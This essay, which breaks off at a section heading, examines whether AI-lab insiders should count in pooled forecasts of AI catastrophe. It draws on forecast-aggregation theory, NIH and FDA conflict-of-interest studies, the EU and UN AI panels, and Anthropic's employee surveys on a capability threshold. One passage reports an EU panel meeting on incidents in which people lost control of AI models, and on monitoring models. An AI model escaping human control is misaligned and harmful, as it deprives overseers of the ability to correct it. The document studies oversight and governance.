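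In the paper's main model, each expert says only whether the probability is high or low, and the truthful experts are all equally accurate. The organiser turns these answers into a forecast and compares its average error with that of someone who sees only the truthful answers and knows how they are related. If error means the distance between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which drops the k highest and k lowest answers when there may be up to k adversaries, then averages the rest. For example, if two of ten experts may be adversaries and seven say "high", the organiser removes two "high" and two "low" answers. Five of the remaining six answers are "high", so the forecast is 83 percent.

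Trimming is the best worst-case rule only while adversaries are a small enough share of the pool, and the limit depends on how accurate the honest experts are. If high and low outcomes are equally common and honest experts are right 80 percent of the time, Guo and Kong's formula puts the limit at 37.5 percent of the pool. If they are right only 60 percent of the time, the limit is about 17 percent. Above the limit, the best worst-case rule ignores every answer and always gives the same forecast.

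In the ten-person example, the insiders are 40 percent of the pool. If the organiser feared that all of them were adversaries and could not identify them, trimming would be the best rule only if the honest experts were right at least five times in six. But the organiser does know who the insiders are, so in this extreme case exclusion is clearly better, because it would leave six honest answers instead of none. The anonymous model better fits outsiders who hide a financial tie to a laboratory.

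Squared error, which the Brier score uses, calls for more caution. The organiser needs to know how common the event is and how accurate the honest experts are. If it knows neither, the forecast with the smallest worst-case error is always 50 percent, even without adversaries. With the 80 percent accuracy above and two possible adversaries among ten experts, the best forecast stays between about 27 and 73 percent, even if all ten agree.

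Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image-recognition models plus added adversarial ones. When the adversaries always opposed the majority, the rule designed for squared error beat both plain averaging and a majority vote. When a few adversaries answered at random, plain averaging did better because the rule was too cautious.

The results are worse when experts report probabilities, as they do in most AI forecasts. Suppose one expert knows the outcome, and all the other honest experts know nothing and say 50 percent. A single adversary can say zero when the informed expert says 100 percent, and 100 percent when the informed expert says zero. The organiser sees the same set of numbers either way and can do no better than forecasting 50 percent. The expected Brier score is then 0.25 worse than the informed expert's. Arieli and colleagues found a rule that limits this loss to 0.026 for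 two honest experts with independent evidence.

These worst cases exaggerate the danger from laboratory staff, who have no obvious reason to skew a forecast in whichever direction does the most damage. But an organiser could be in much the same position with one informed insider and one colleague who contradicts them, because both would seem equally qualified.

More detailed questions might help to distinguish them. In *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) show that organisers can combine evidence much better if they ask experts structured questions about their information as well as asking for their forecasts. In their model, the pool's error falls steadily as organisers ask more questions. Their method gives experts a reason to report their beliefs truthfully, but an insider who gains from the published figure has a competing reason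 not to.

### What exclusion does not prevent

Exclusion prevents insiders from manipulating the pool directly, but outsiders still read company reports, watch interviews with executives and use benchmark results that the laboratories chose to publish. Suppose an executive publicly gives an event a 90 percent chance, and each outsider moves a fifth of the way towards that figure in log-odds. An outsider who would have said 20 percent now says 34 percent. The result is the same as if the organiser had included the executive in the pool with 20 percent of the weight.

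Medians and trimmed means offer little protection against this kind of influence, because the outsiders' forecasts all shift together and none looks extreme. Adding more outsiders doesn't help if they read the same claims. The organiser could measure the effect of a major company announcement by collecting forecasts before and after it. But the organiser still couldn't tell from the shift alone whether it was a mistake, since the announcement might contain real evidence.

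Excluding insiders can also give them more reason to exaggerate in public. An insider who can't submit a forecast can influence the pool only by persuading the people who can, through public statements that are harder to score than forecasts. An organiser can leave insiders out of the combined figure but still collect their forecasts and score them later.

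## What happened in other fields when conflicted experts were kept or removed?

Grant committees and drug panels often have to choose between experts who know a subject well and experts who have no stake in the result. In the main study of grants, researchers estimated that removing reviewers close to an applicant's field would have slightly lowered the quality of the funded research. On US drug panels, members with company ties seldom decided the outcome. After a law kept most of them out, the panels had less expertise and voted for approval more often.

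These results give some support to keeping biased experts, but they come from fields with thousands of similar decisions, many of which researchers could later compare with outcomes. Forecasting AI catastrophe offers no such large set of similar cases and no outcomes to compare the forecasts with.

### Grant reviewers who work in the applicant's field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards most of its research money on the advice of committees of working scientists. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

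Good scientists are cited more, so applicants with close reviewers might simply be better. To address this, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Permanent members serve for four years, while temporary members join as needed. Both groups have similar qualifications, but permanent members have more influence and usually write the first assessments. The online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that the applicants she compared were of similar quality, as the method requires.

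Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants often propose research that is nearly finished and publish it even without a grant, so she matched application titles to later articles and counted the articles' citations. She used only articles that appeared too soon for the grant to have affected them.

Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. Close reviewers were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. If the committees had treated these applicants as unrelated to their permanent members, the quality of funded research would have been 2 to 3 percent lower. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The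 study is therefore better evidence that excluding close reviewers would not have helped than that it would have done much harm.

Li could separate expertise from bias because they have different effects. On a plot of an applicant's chance of funding against quality, better information makes the line steeper, and bias in the applicant's favour raises the whole line. An organiser could look for the same pattern in forecasts. Suppose that half the AI events on a long list happened, and that insiders had given an average of 75 percent to those that happened and 45 percent to those that did not, while outsiders had given 50 and 35 percent. The insiders' gap is twice as wide, which suggests that they knew more, although bolder forecasters with the same information would also show a wider gap. The insiders' average across all the events is 60 percent, which is 10 points too high because only 50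 percent happened. Subtracting 10 points from each of their forecasts would correct that bias and keep their knowledge. A similar correction for individual biases improved stock analysts' forecasts.

### How much bias can a decision-maker tolerate?

Li's model of a biased reviewer builds on Crawford and Sobel's work on cheap talk, but the committee can only fund or reject a project. Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the committee can get a value of 60 by spending the money elsewhere. The average project is worth 50, so a committee with no information should reject every project. A reviewer who knows each project's value but gains personally from its approval will recommend some projects worth less than 60.

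| Reviewer's personal gain from approval | Reviewer recommends projects worth more than | Committee's average result |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | – | 60 |
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 10 | 50 | 67.5 |
| 20 | 40 | 66 |
| 40 | 20 | 60 |

A reviewer with a bias of 20 still provides three quarters of the benefit of an unbiased one. The loss grows with the square of the bias, so at 40 the advice is worthless, and above 40 the committee should ignore it. An AI agency deciding whether to require extra safeguards faces a similar choice, but it would need to know roughly how biased its advisers were.

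The NIH case also differs because the reviewers' bias came from a research interest they shared with the applicant, whereas an AI laboratory employee may own shares in the company whose model is in question. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality too, because scientists in a popular field may cite one another for the same reasons they fund one another.

Li's estimate also leaves out any effect on who applies. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li's concern that researchers who expect bias against their field will put less effort into their work and applications. Li also worries that a field will discourage newcomers if it looks like a club, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017). Outsiders might similarly stop contributing to an AI forecast if they thought company staff dominated it.

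Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition as an experiment and found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) also cites evidence from a blinded experiment that closer reviewers were harsher. Perhaps specialists see more faults in familiar work but support colleagues whose names they recognise. An organiser who assumed NIH-style favouritism would have corrected these scores in the wrong direction.

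### Did conflicted votes decide drug recommendations?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether drugs are safe and effective. Many of these experts have consulted for drug companies, received research money from them or owned their shares. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 panel meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one panel member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but the FDA excluded only 1 percent of members.

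The researchers could analyse votes from 76 meetings. Removing everyone with a conflict would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, made it more favourable at eight and left it unchanged at four. The other meetings had no conflicts to remove. The majority would not have changed at any meeting.

The FDA then paid for a larger study. Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009), in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*, added later meetings and panels on vaccines and medical devices, for a total of 172 meetings. Excluding members with conflicts would have changed seven results at the 139 meetings where someone had one. Four clear results would have become draws, and two draws would have become clear results. The only reversal would have been a 2007 vote of nine to six supporting the safety of FluMist, a nasal flu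 vaccine, in young children.

Removing conflicted members from a panel can substantially reduce support for a drug without changing the panel's recommendation. Suppose a panel supports a drug by eight votes to five, and two of the eight supporters have conflicts. Without them the vote is six to five, so the panel still recommends the drug, but support falls from 62 to 55 percent. The same drop in a pooled AI forecast would change the decision of an agency that acts only when the forecast reaches 60 percent. The drug studies are therefore weak evidence that excluding insiders would leave a published probability unchanged. They also include many easy cases, since 34 of the 76 votes that Lurie and colleagues analysed were unanimous.

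Conflicted members' votes did change the result of one close decision. In 2005 a panel considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent among members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but did not count it, because it took place after their study period and the FDA classed it as a general discussion. Even if conflicts rarely change a result, they may do so in a case that affects many patients.

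Both studies had sponsors with an interest in the subject. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about its advisers' finances. The FDA paid for the other study, which examined its own panels. Both nevertheless found that removing conflicted members would have changed few recommendations.

### Which ties went with favourable votes?

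Both studies combined many kinds of financial tie. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared different kinds, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. The odds were 1.16 times as high for members with ties to both the maker and its rivals, a difference that could easily be chance, and 4.97 times as high for members who served on advisory boards only for the maker.

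If a member without ties had a 60 percent chance of supporting the drug, these ratios would correspond to the following chances.

| Member's financial ties | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Both the maker and its rivals | 64% |
| The maker only | 69% |
| Advisory boards for the maker only | 88% |

Payment may not explain the whole gap for advisory boards. Companies can choose advisers who already like their products, just as AI laboratories attract people who already expect rapid progress. Voting records alone can't separate the two explanations.

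Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and that screening advisers by the number of ties would exclude good ones along with bad. In a pool of AI forecasts, the differences between ties matter most for people who are neither insiders nor outsiders. A professor with grants from three competing laboratories may be less inclined to favour any of them than one who advises a single laboratory. However, if the question concerns regulation of the whole industry, all three laboratories may want the same answer.

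Ackerley and colleagues found that panel members with a financial stake in a drug's competitor cast 95 votes in favour of the drug, compared with about 82 expected from the votes of colleagues without conflicts. This is the opposite of what their financial interests would suggest. Lurie and colleagues had seen the same pattern and suggested that any company tie might be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry. A rule that excludes people only when their own company is involved would miss such an attitude.

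The conflicted voters on the drug panels were mostly academics and doctors with outside income. The drug company's own employees could present evidence to the panel but could not vote. Full-time employees of an AI laboratory are more like those company employees than like the panel members, so the finding that conflicted votes changed little may not apply to them.

### What happened after the FDA tightened its rules

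In 2007 Congress limited how many waivers the FDA could give to conflicted panel members, which offers some evidence of what exclusion does in practice. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that whether conflicts affected votes depended on how a conflict was defined. Members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to vote for approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to.

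Cooper and Golec report that when the law effectively removed conflicted members, the panels' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval increased. Supporters of the law had expected approval votes to fall. They may have risen because less specialised members found fewer problems in the evidence. But this was not a randomised experiment, and the drugs the panels reviewed may also have changed.

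In an earlier report, *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) tried to judge whether conflicted members voted correctly by comparing their votes with the FDA's final decisions and with movements in the company's share price. Conflicted members who recommended approval agreed with the FDA more often than other members did, but the two groups' votes matched share price movements about equally well. The FDA's decision is a doubtful standard, though, because the agency hears the panel's advice before deciding. Both its staff and investors could also be wrong about a drug's safety. The board of the institute that published the report included a lawyer from the drug company Pfizer.

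How much expertise a panel loses depends partly on how widely it recruits. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the FDA and industry wanted the same leading experts, but that wider outreach might have produced more candidates. An FDA-commissioned review, described in The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*, concluded that conflict-free panels would be expensive and might be impossible in some fields. But Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 panels they studied had kept conflict rates at or below 20 percent.

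Congress removed the limit on waivers in 2012. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes the current rules, which let the FDA admit a conflicted expert if the need for their service outweighs the potential conflict. Across 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers from 2018 to 2025, the agency issued 496 invitations to panel members, which led to 15 recusals and one financial waiver. In 2019 the FDA withdrew its public explanation of how it makes these decisions, and it had not replaced it by March 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it treated similar cases alike. They would be equally unable to check the organiser of an AI risk forecast who weighed expertise against conflict person by person, unless the organiser published the reasons.

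Removing conflicts also does not guarantee trust. PharmaVoice reports that the conflict rate on the main US vaccine advisory committee fell from nearly 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. The US health secretary still dismissed all 17 members in 2025 after criticising the enforcement of conflict rules. Critics may likewise pay little attention when an organiser excludes insiders to make a forecast more credible.

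Rules that apply only to voters can also leave people with conflicts other ways to influence a decision. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affected members' votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, where speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, companies had paid for a speaker's travel on 47 occasions.

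Panels also include patient and consumer representatives. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, note that the FDA has given less attention to these representatives' ties than to scientists' ties. In a pooled AI forecast, a forecaster from a charity or research institute could look like an outsider even if an AI laboratory funded much of the organisation's work.

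### Why medical reviewers keep industry-funded trials

Drug companies also pay for many of the trials that doctors rely on. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has examined whether this funding affects the results. An early version of its review, described in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, covered 48 studies and found that industry-funded research was more likely to report benefits, less likely to find harms and more likely to conclude that a treatment worked. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 2017 update covered 75 studies, which compared more than 8,000 trials, and reached similar results.

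In the update, industry-funded research was 1.27 times as likely to report a favourable effect and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Its conclusions also agreed less often with its own results, which suggests that a sponsor can influence the interpretation of a trial as well as the data. A reader could use the data and draw a different conclusion.

Drug companies could get a high rate of favourable results even if everyone ran their trials honestly, because they have seen the early tests and are more likely to pay for large trials of drugs they expect to work. But they can also raise the rate by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or leaving disappointing results unpublished. Lab insiders' high forecasts of AI capability are ambiguous in the same way, since they could reflect inside knowledge or bias.

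The amount of company control may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of the trials funded only by industry and in 80 percent of those that also had other funding. This comparison has the same ambiguity, since companies may seek partners for their less certain projects.

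Cochrane's reviewers generally keep industry-funded trials and report who paid for them. For many new drugs, the manufacturer has run all the large trials, so excluding them would leave almost nothing to review. Reviewers can also inspect a trial's methods, and they check how patients were assigned to treatments, whether doctors knew who received which drug, and whether the researchers reported the outcomes they had planned to measure. Of 409 highly cited trials, 359 had a full protocol available and 336 had a statistical analysis plan, but only five made their data available.

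In 2013 Cochrane published opposing articles on whether industry funding should itself count as a source of bias. Lisa Bero argued that it should, because the usual checks did not explain why sponsored trials had more favourable results. Jonathan Sterne argued that reviewers should look for the specific faults that funding might cause, such as missing results, and mark a trial down for those. A well-run company trial would keep its full value under Sterne's approach, while Bero's would still leave some doubt about it.

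Sterne's approach is hard to apply to an AI forecast because a probability has no protocol, so an organiser who sees only an employee's answer of 70 percent can't check how they reached it. The approach becomes more practical if the employee also supplies the test results, the trend they extended and the steps between them. The organiser could then discount a weak step instead of the whole forecast. For a forecast of human extinction, most of the steps are judgements that nobody can test, so Bero's doubt would remain.

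### Letting conflicted experts inform but not judge

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classifies substances by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. A working group of scientists without disqualifying conflicts of interest makes each evaluation. An expert who has a conflict but also has essential knowledge can attend as an invited specialist. Invited specialists answer questions and join discussions, but they may not chair a meeting, write text that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the evaluation.

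The role also applies to people with ties outside industry. When the agency evaluated the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, its invited specialist received a part-time salary from an environmental campaign group. An organiser of AI risk forecasts following this example would apply the same rule to employees of AI laboratories and to paid campaigners for AI regulation.

In an AI pool, insiders could explain their company's test results to the outsiders and leave before anyone made a forecast. The six outsiders in the ten-person example had a mean forecast of 22.5 percent. If they learned that the model had already passed most of the relevant tests, their mean might rise to 40 percent, even though the pool would include no insider forecasts.

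This depends on what insiders are free to disclose. The cancer agency relies on openly available research, so the working group can check what an invited specialist tells it. AI insiders are most useful for their knowledge of unpublished results, which outsiders can't check and which employees may have promised to keep secret. An employee may be able to give a forecast of 70 percent without revealing the test behind it. If the organiser doesn't accept the forecast and the company doesn't let the employee explain it, the pool gets no benefit from what the employee knows. Discussion also gives insiders a chance to persuade the forecasters, so the agency's design reduces their influence without removing it.

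Engineers who estimate earthquake risk at US nuclear plants separate the roles differently. In the 1980s, two large studies of plants in the eastern United States produced very different estimates, even though both had consulted experts. In one of them, a single expert's unusual model of ground shaking greatly affected the mean. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee investigated and published new guidance in 1997.

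Under this guidance, a proponent argues for a particular model, often one they developed. An evaluator considers all competing models, questions their proponents and decides how much weight each model deserves. Resource experts supply data without arguing for any model. Evaluators must represent the full range of technically defensible views, including those they don't share. A separate review panel watches the process and can object if the evaluators ignore a serious model or fail to explain a weight. A scientist can act as both proponent and evaluator, but must make clear which role they are in.

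For AI, staff from several laboratories could present their cases as proponents, alongside academics who expect slower progress. Evaluators would then assign the weights. This suits disputes about how to interpret evidence better than a simple vote, because four people who favour the same model count as one argument instead of four. Capability and harm could also have different evaluators, so that people who understand hospitals or power grids could assess a laboratory's claims about how its AI might affect them.

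The seismic design mainly addresses scientists' attachment to their own theories. It does less about financial conflicts of interest, and plant owners often pay for the studies of their own sites. The more thorough versions also take several years, by which time a forecast about the next AI model would be useless. The method is better suited to questions that an organiser might revisit only occasionally, such as the chance of catastrophe this century.

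Seismic studies for nuclear plants are the hardest place to test whether separating proponents from evaluators improves accuracy. They estimate the chance of shaking so strong that it may occur less than once in 10,000 years at a given site, and no plant has a record long enough to show whether the separation improved those estimates. But engineers can check the written reason for each weight and recalculate the result if they disagree with one.

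## Which AI bodies exclude insiders, and which rely on them?

The European Union bars insiders from its scientific panel on AI. The United Nations admits them if they disclose their interests. Insiders' employers can comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which other people write. Anthropic has used its employees' opinions to help decide whether a model had reached a danger threshold.

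These bodies generally vote, agree on a text or compare a model with a threshold instead of publishing a pooled probability, so insiders' influence depends on which of those steps they can take part in.

| Body or process | Do lab insiders judge? | Do they advise? |
|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | No | They can give evidence at hearings |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Their companies review a draft |
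| UN scientific panel | Yes, as a small minority | Yes, as members |
| Anthropic's staff surveys | Yes, they are the only respondents | The company makes the final decision |

### The EU keeps company staff off its panel

The EU's AI Act created a panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. Article 68 of the act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires members to be independent of any organisation that develops AI systems or models (a "provider"). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a provider during their two-year term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any other interests, including those of close relatives, that might reasonably seem to compromise their independence, and the Commission publishes the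 declarations.

This rule excludes more than lab insiders because it also covers companies that make modest AI products, but it does not automatically exclude former staff. Two of the panel's members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft would have required members to have no conflict of interest at all, which could have ruled out many academics.

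Besides giving advice, the panel can send a qualified alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act, if a simple majority of its members believes that a model poses a serious risk. The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use the Commission's powers, which include demanding documents, evaluating the model and requiring the provider to reduce the risk.

A majority vote of this kind works much like a median. Suppose all 60 members vote, and each supports an alert if they put the probability of serious harm above 10 percent. The alert needs 31 votes, so it passes only if the lower of the two middle forecasts is above 10 percent. A few insiders on the panel could change the result only if the vote was close, however extreme their views were.

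Because the panel excludes insiders, it has to request private information from companies. A member leading one of its tasks can ask for a company's documents if a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it approves, only that member and the task's contributors (normally two) can see the documents, and only for a limited time. The other 57 members might have to vote on an alert without seeing the strongest evidence for it.

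Insiders can also speak directly to the panel at a hearing, which the chair can have organised if three members ask for one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. The cancer agency similarly lets specialists with conflicts of interest inform a decision without making it.

The panel has already had to consider events that companies know the most about. The European Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss incidents in which people had lost control of AI models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and whether AI is starting to improve itself.

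### The UN admits them and asks for disclosure

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) bars UN employees from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but not employees of AI companies. It requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and to keep doing so if appointed, whereas an earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) only encouraged disclosure. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share an affiliation or nationality.

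The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists at least two lab insiders: Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta. Other members work for Microsoft, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

If the panel averaged its members' forecasts, two insiders would have 5 percent of the weight. Even if their forecasts averaged 30 points higher than everyone else's, removing them would lower the mean by only 1.5 points. But the panel writes reports, so a persuasive member can have much more than one fortieth of the influence over a passage.

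The United Nations' *FAQ* says that disclosure and service in a personal capacity help keep the panel impartial, and that the UN does not review or approve its findings. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, objected that the panel's first report included no declarations of individual members' interests. The report also presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point, so readers could not tell whether the company employees had disagreed with other members, or about what.

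Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They recommend that the UN panel publish its members' declarations and create a committee with rules on when members must step aside. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

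Part of the difficulty goes back to the panel's founding, when governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The resolution did not specify how the panel's rules of procedure would be set. At the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

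Tucker and colleagues also criticise the panel's evidence. The panel warned in its report that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its claims about capability relied heavily on results from developers and organisations close to them. A ban on company employees would not have changed this reliance.

### The Safety Report separates writers from reviewers

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on advanced AI for governments. In the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), no writer lists an affiliation with a frontier AI company. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft, as did civil society groups, senior researchers and nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and used the reviewers' comments "where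 appropriate".

A company can therefore correct a mistake or argue against a conclusion, but it cannot insist on a change. The list of reviewers shows which companies had the chance to influence the text, but not whether or how they did. The procedures for the first edition, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), also called for transparency about contributors' interests. The chair had the final say over the wording, and the governments' nominees could have any remaining disagreement noted in a footnote or appendix.

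The 2026 report relies on insiders more for its evidence than for its writing. It says that companies released some models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Its evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks includes the companies' own security analyses. It also draws on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose LEAP panel includes a few laboratory employees.

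A stricter standard of evidence would have a drawback. Experts who met to discuss how the world might reach scientific agreement about AI's risks concluded that emphasizing peer-reviewed research would leave out the most current information, because AI companies hold it privately (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

Some experts contribute to more than one of these bodies. Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. At least ten of the EU panel's 60 members, including its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report. Agreement among the three bodies about a risk would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement among three groups with no experts in common.

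### Anthropic asked its own staff

Anthropic's safety policy included a threshold, AI R&D-4, that a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic first tried to show that its models were below the threshold by giving them research and programming tasks, but the models became too good at those tasks for the results to show whether they had crossed it.

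In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said the model's scores were roughly at the point where the company could no longer easily rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. The company therefore also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily for programming, none of whom thought it could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job.

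Those employees were well placed to know what such a job involves, but there were only 18 of them. If 5 percent of all such users disagreed, a random sample of 18 would still have about a 40 percent chance of being unanimous. The employees also worked for the company whose model they were judging.

Anthropic's policy required strong security for any model that crossed the threshold, along with an argument that the model was unlikely to pursue harmful goals of its own. The company had decided to write such an argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, so less depended on the answer. An employee who wanted to spare the company that work would have had less reason to say no. A forecast organiser could also reduce how much depends on insiders' answers by asking them before anyone attaches a regulatory trigger to the result.

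For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic relied mostly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The main question was whether the model could directly replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of another threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR, which saw unpublished details of the survey, found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. A more accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the probability below 50 percent and one did not say.

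Even the corrected result is weak evidence about the level of risk, because someone who thinks the probability is 1 percent must choose the same answer as someone who thinks it is 49 percent. If all 15 had privately put it at 40 percent, their mean forecast would have been far too high to call the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 percent, or letting people give any percentage.

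Following up only one kind of answer can also bias a survey, even if nobody feels pressure. Suppose that four of the 16 respondents really believe a model could replace a researcher, but one of them ticks the wrong box, as do two of the other 12. The first count would be five. If the company checks only those five, it corrects the two mistaken answers and reports three, missing the believer who ticked the wrong box. Checking all 16 would give the correct count of four.

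METR also worried that Anthropic employees might feel pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation, although nothing in the summaries it saw suggested that the company had pressed them hard. Employees read in the survey's title and introduction that the company would use it to decide on the safety level, and a heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". In thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU panel, raised similar concerns about groupthink and social pressure.

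According to lifearchitect (2026), in *The Memo*, the respondents' estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30 percent (1.3 times as fast) to 700 percent (eight times as fast), with a median of 100 percent. Differences between their jobs may explain some of this range, but it suggests that an average of 16 such answers is unreliable.

METR doubted that people can judge such effects accurately, because of its own experiments with programmers. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent. That error would make employees overestimate a model, whereas the wording of Anthropic's survey might make them underestimate it, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

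METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. Without that outside evidence, it would probably have disagreed. The insiders' answer may therefore have been right, even though the survey was not enough to establish it.

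METR suggested that Anthropic also track measures that might change before a model can replace a researcher, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes sections on the trajectory of its models' capabilities and on internal measures. These measures also come from inside the company, but an outside reviewer can check a calculation more easily than an employee's impression. Anthropic could also have run a larger survey, since it polled 1,334 employees later that year for its study of expectations.

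### Prediction markets and inside information

On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a probability of 30 percent. The organiser does not assign weights to traders. Traders who stake more money move the price further, and those who are right have more to stake next time.

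The mathematics is simple if traders choose their bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money. The price is then the mean of their forecasts, weighted by wealth. Suppose outsiders hold 90 percent of the money and say 20 percent, while an insider holds the other 10 percent and says 90 percent. The price is

0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27.

The insider's share of the money rises from 10 to 33 percent if the event happens and falls to about 1 percent if it doesn't. The market therefore applies a form of track-record weighting after every question.

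People who favour insider trading on these markets argue that it makes prices more accurate. An employee who has seen a release schedule can profit by correcting a price that is too low, and the price change informs other traders without anyone publishing the schedule. Lying also costs money, because an insider who pushes a price away from the truth gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by pushing it back.

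That protection depends on other traders knowing enough to act. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance of a harmful incident, and an executive sells 100,000 contracts at an average of 15 cents to make the risk look smaller. The expected loss is $5,000, which could be a cheap way to protect a company's reputation. If the main evidence is the executive's private information, outsiders may take the falling price as a sign that the risk is lower.

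Insider trading can also drive outsiders away, because they lose money to people who already know the answer. Kalshi, a US prediction market, prohibits trading on important non-public information, and OpenAI forbids employees from using confidential information for personal gain.

Rules do not keep all insider information out of prediction markets. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. One case does not show how common the practice is or whether it made prices more accurate. But a market price may not be an outside view of a laboratory, because traders can be anonymous and the price doesn't show how much of the money came from insiders.

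Markets are also better suited to forecasting release dates and benchmark results than catastrophe. A trader who correctly bets on human extinction cannot collect the winnings, so neither lab insiders nor outsiders can profit from what they know about that risk.

### Giving outsiders access to private information

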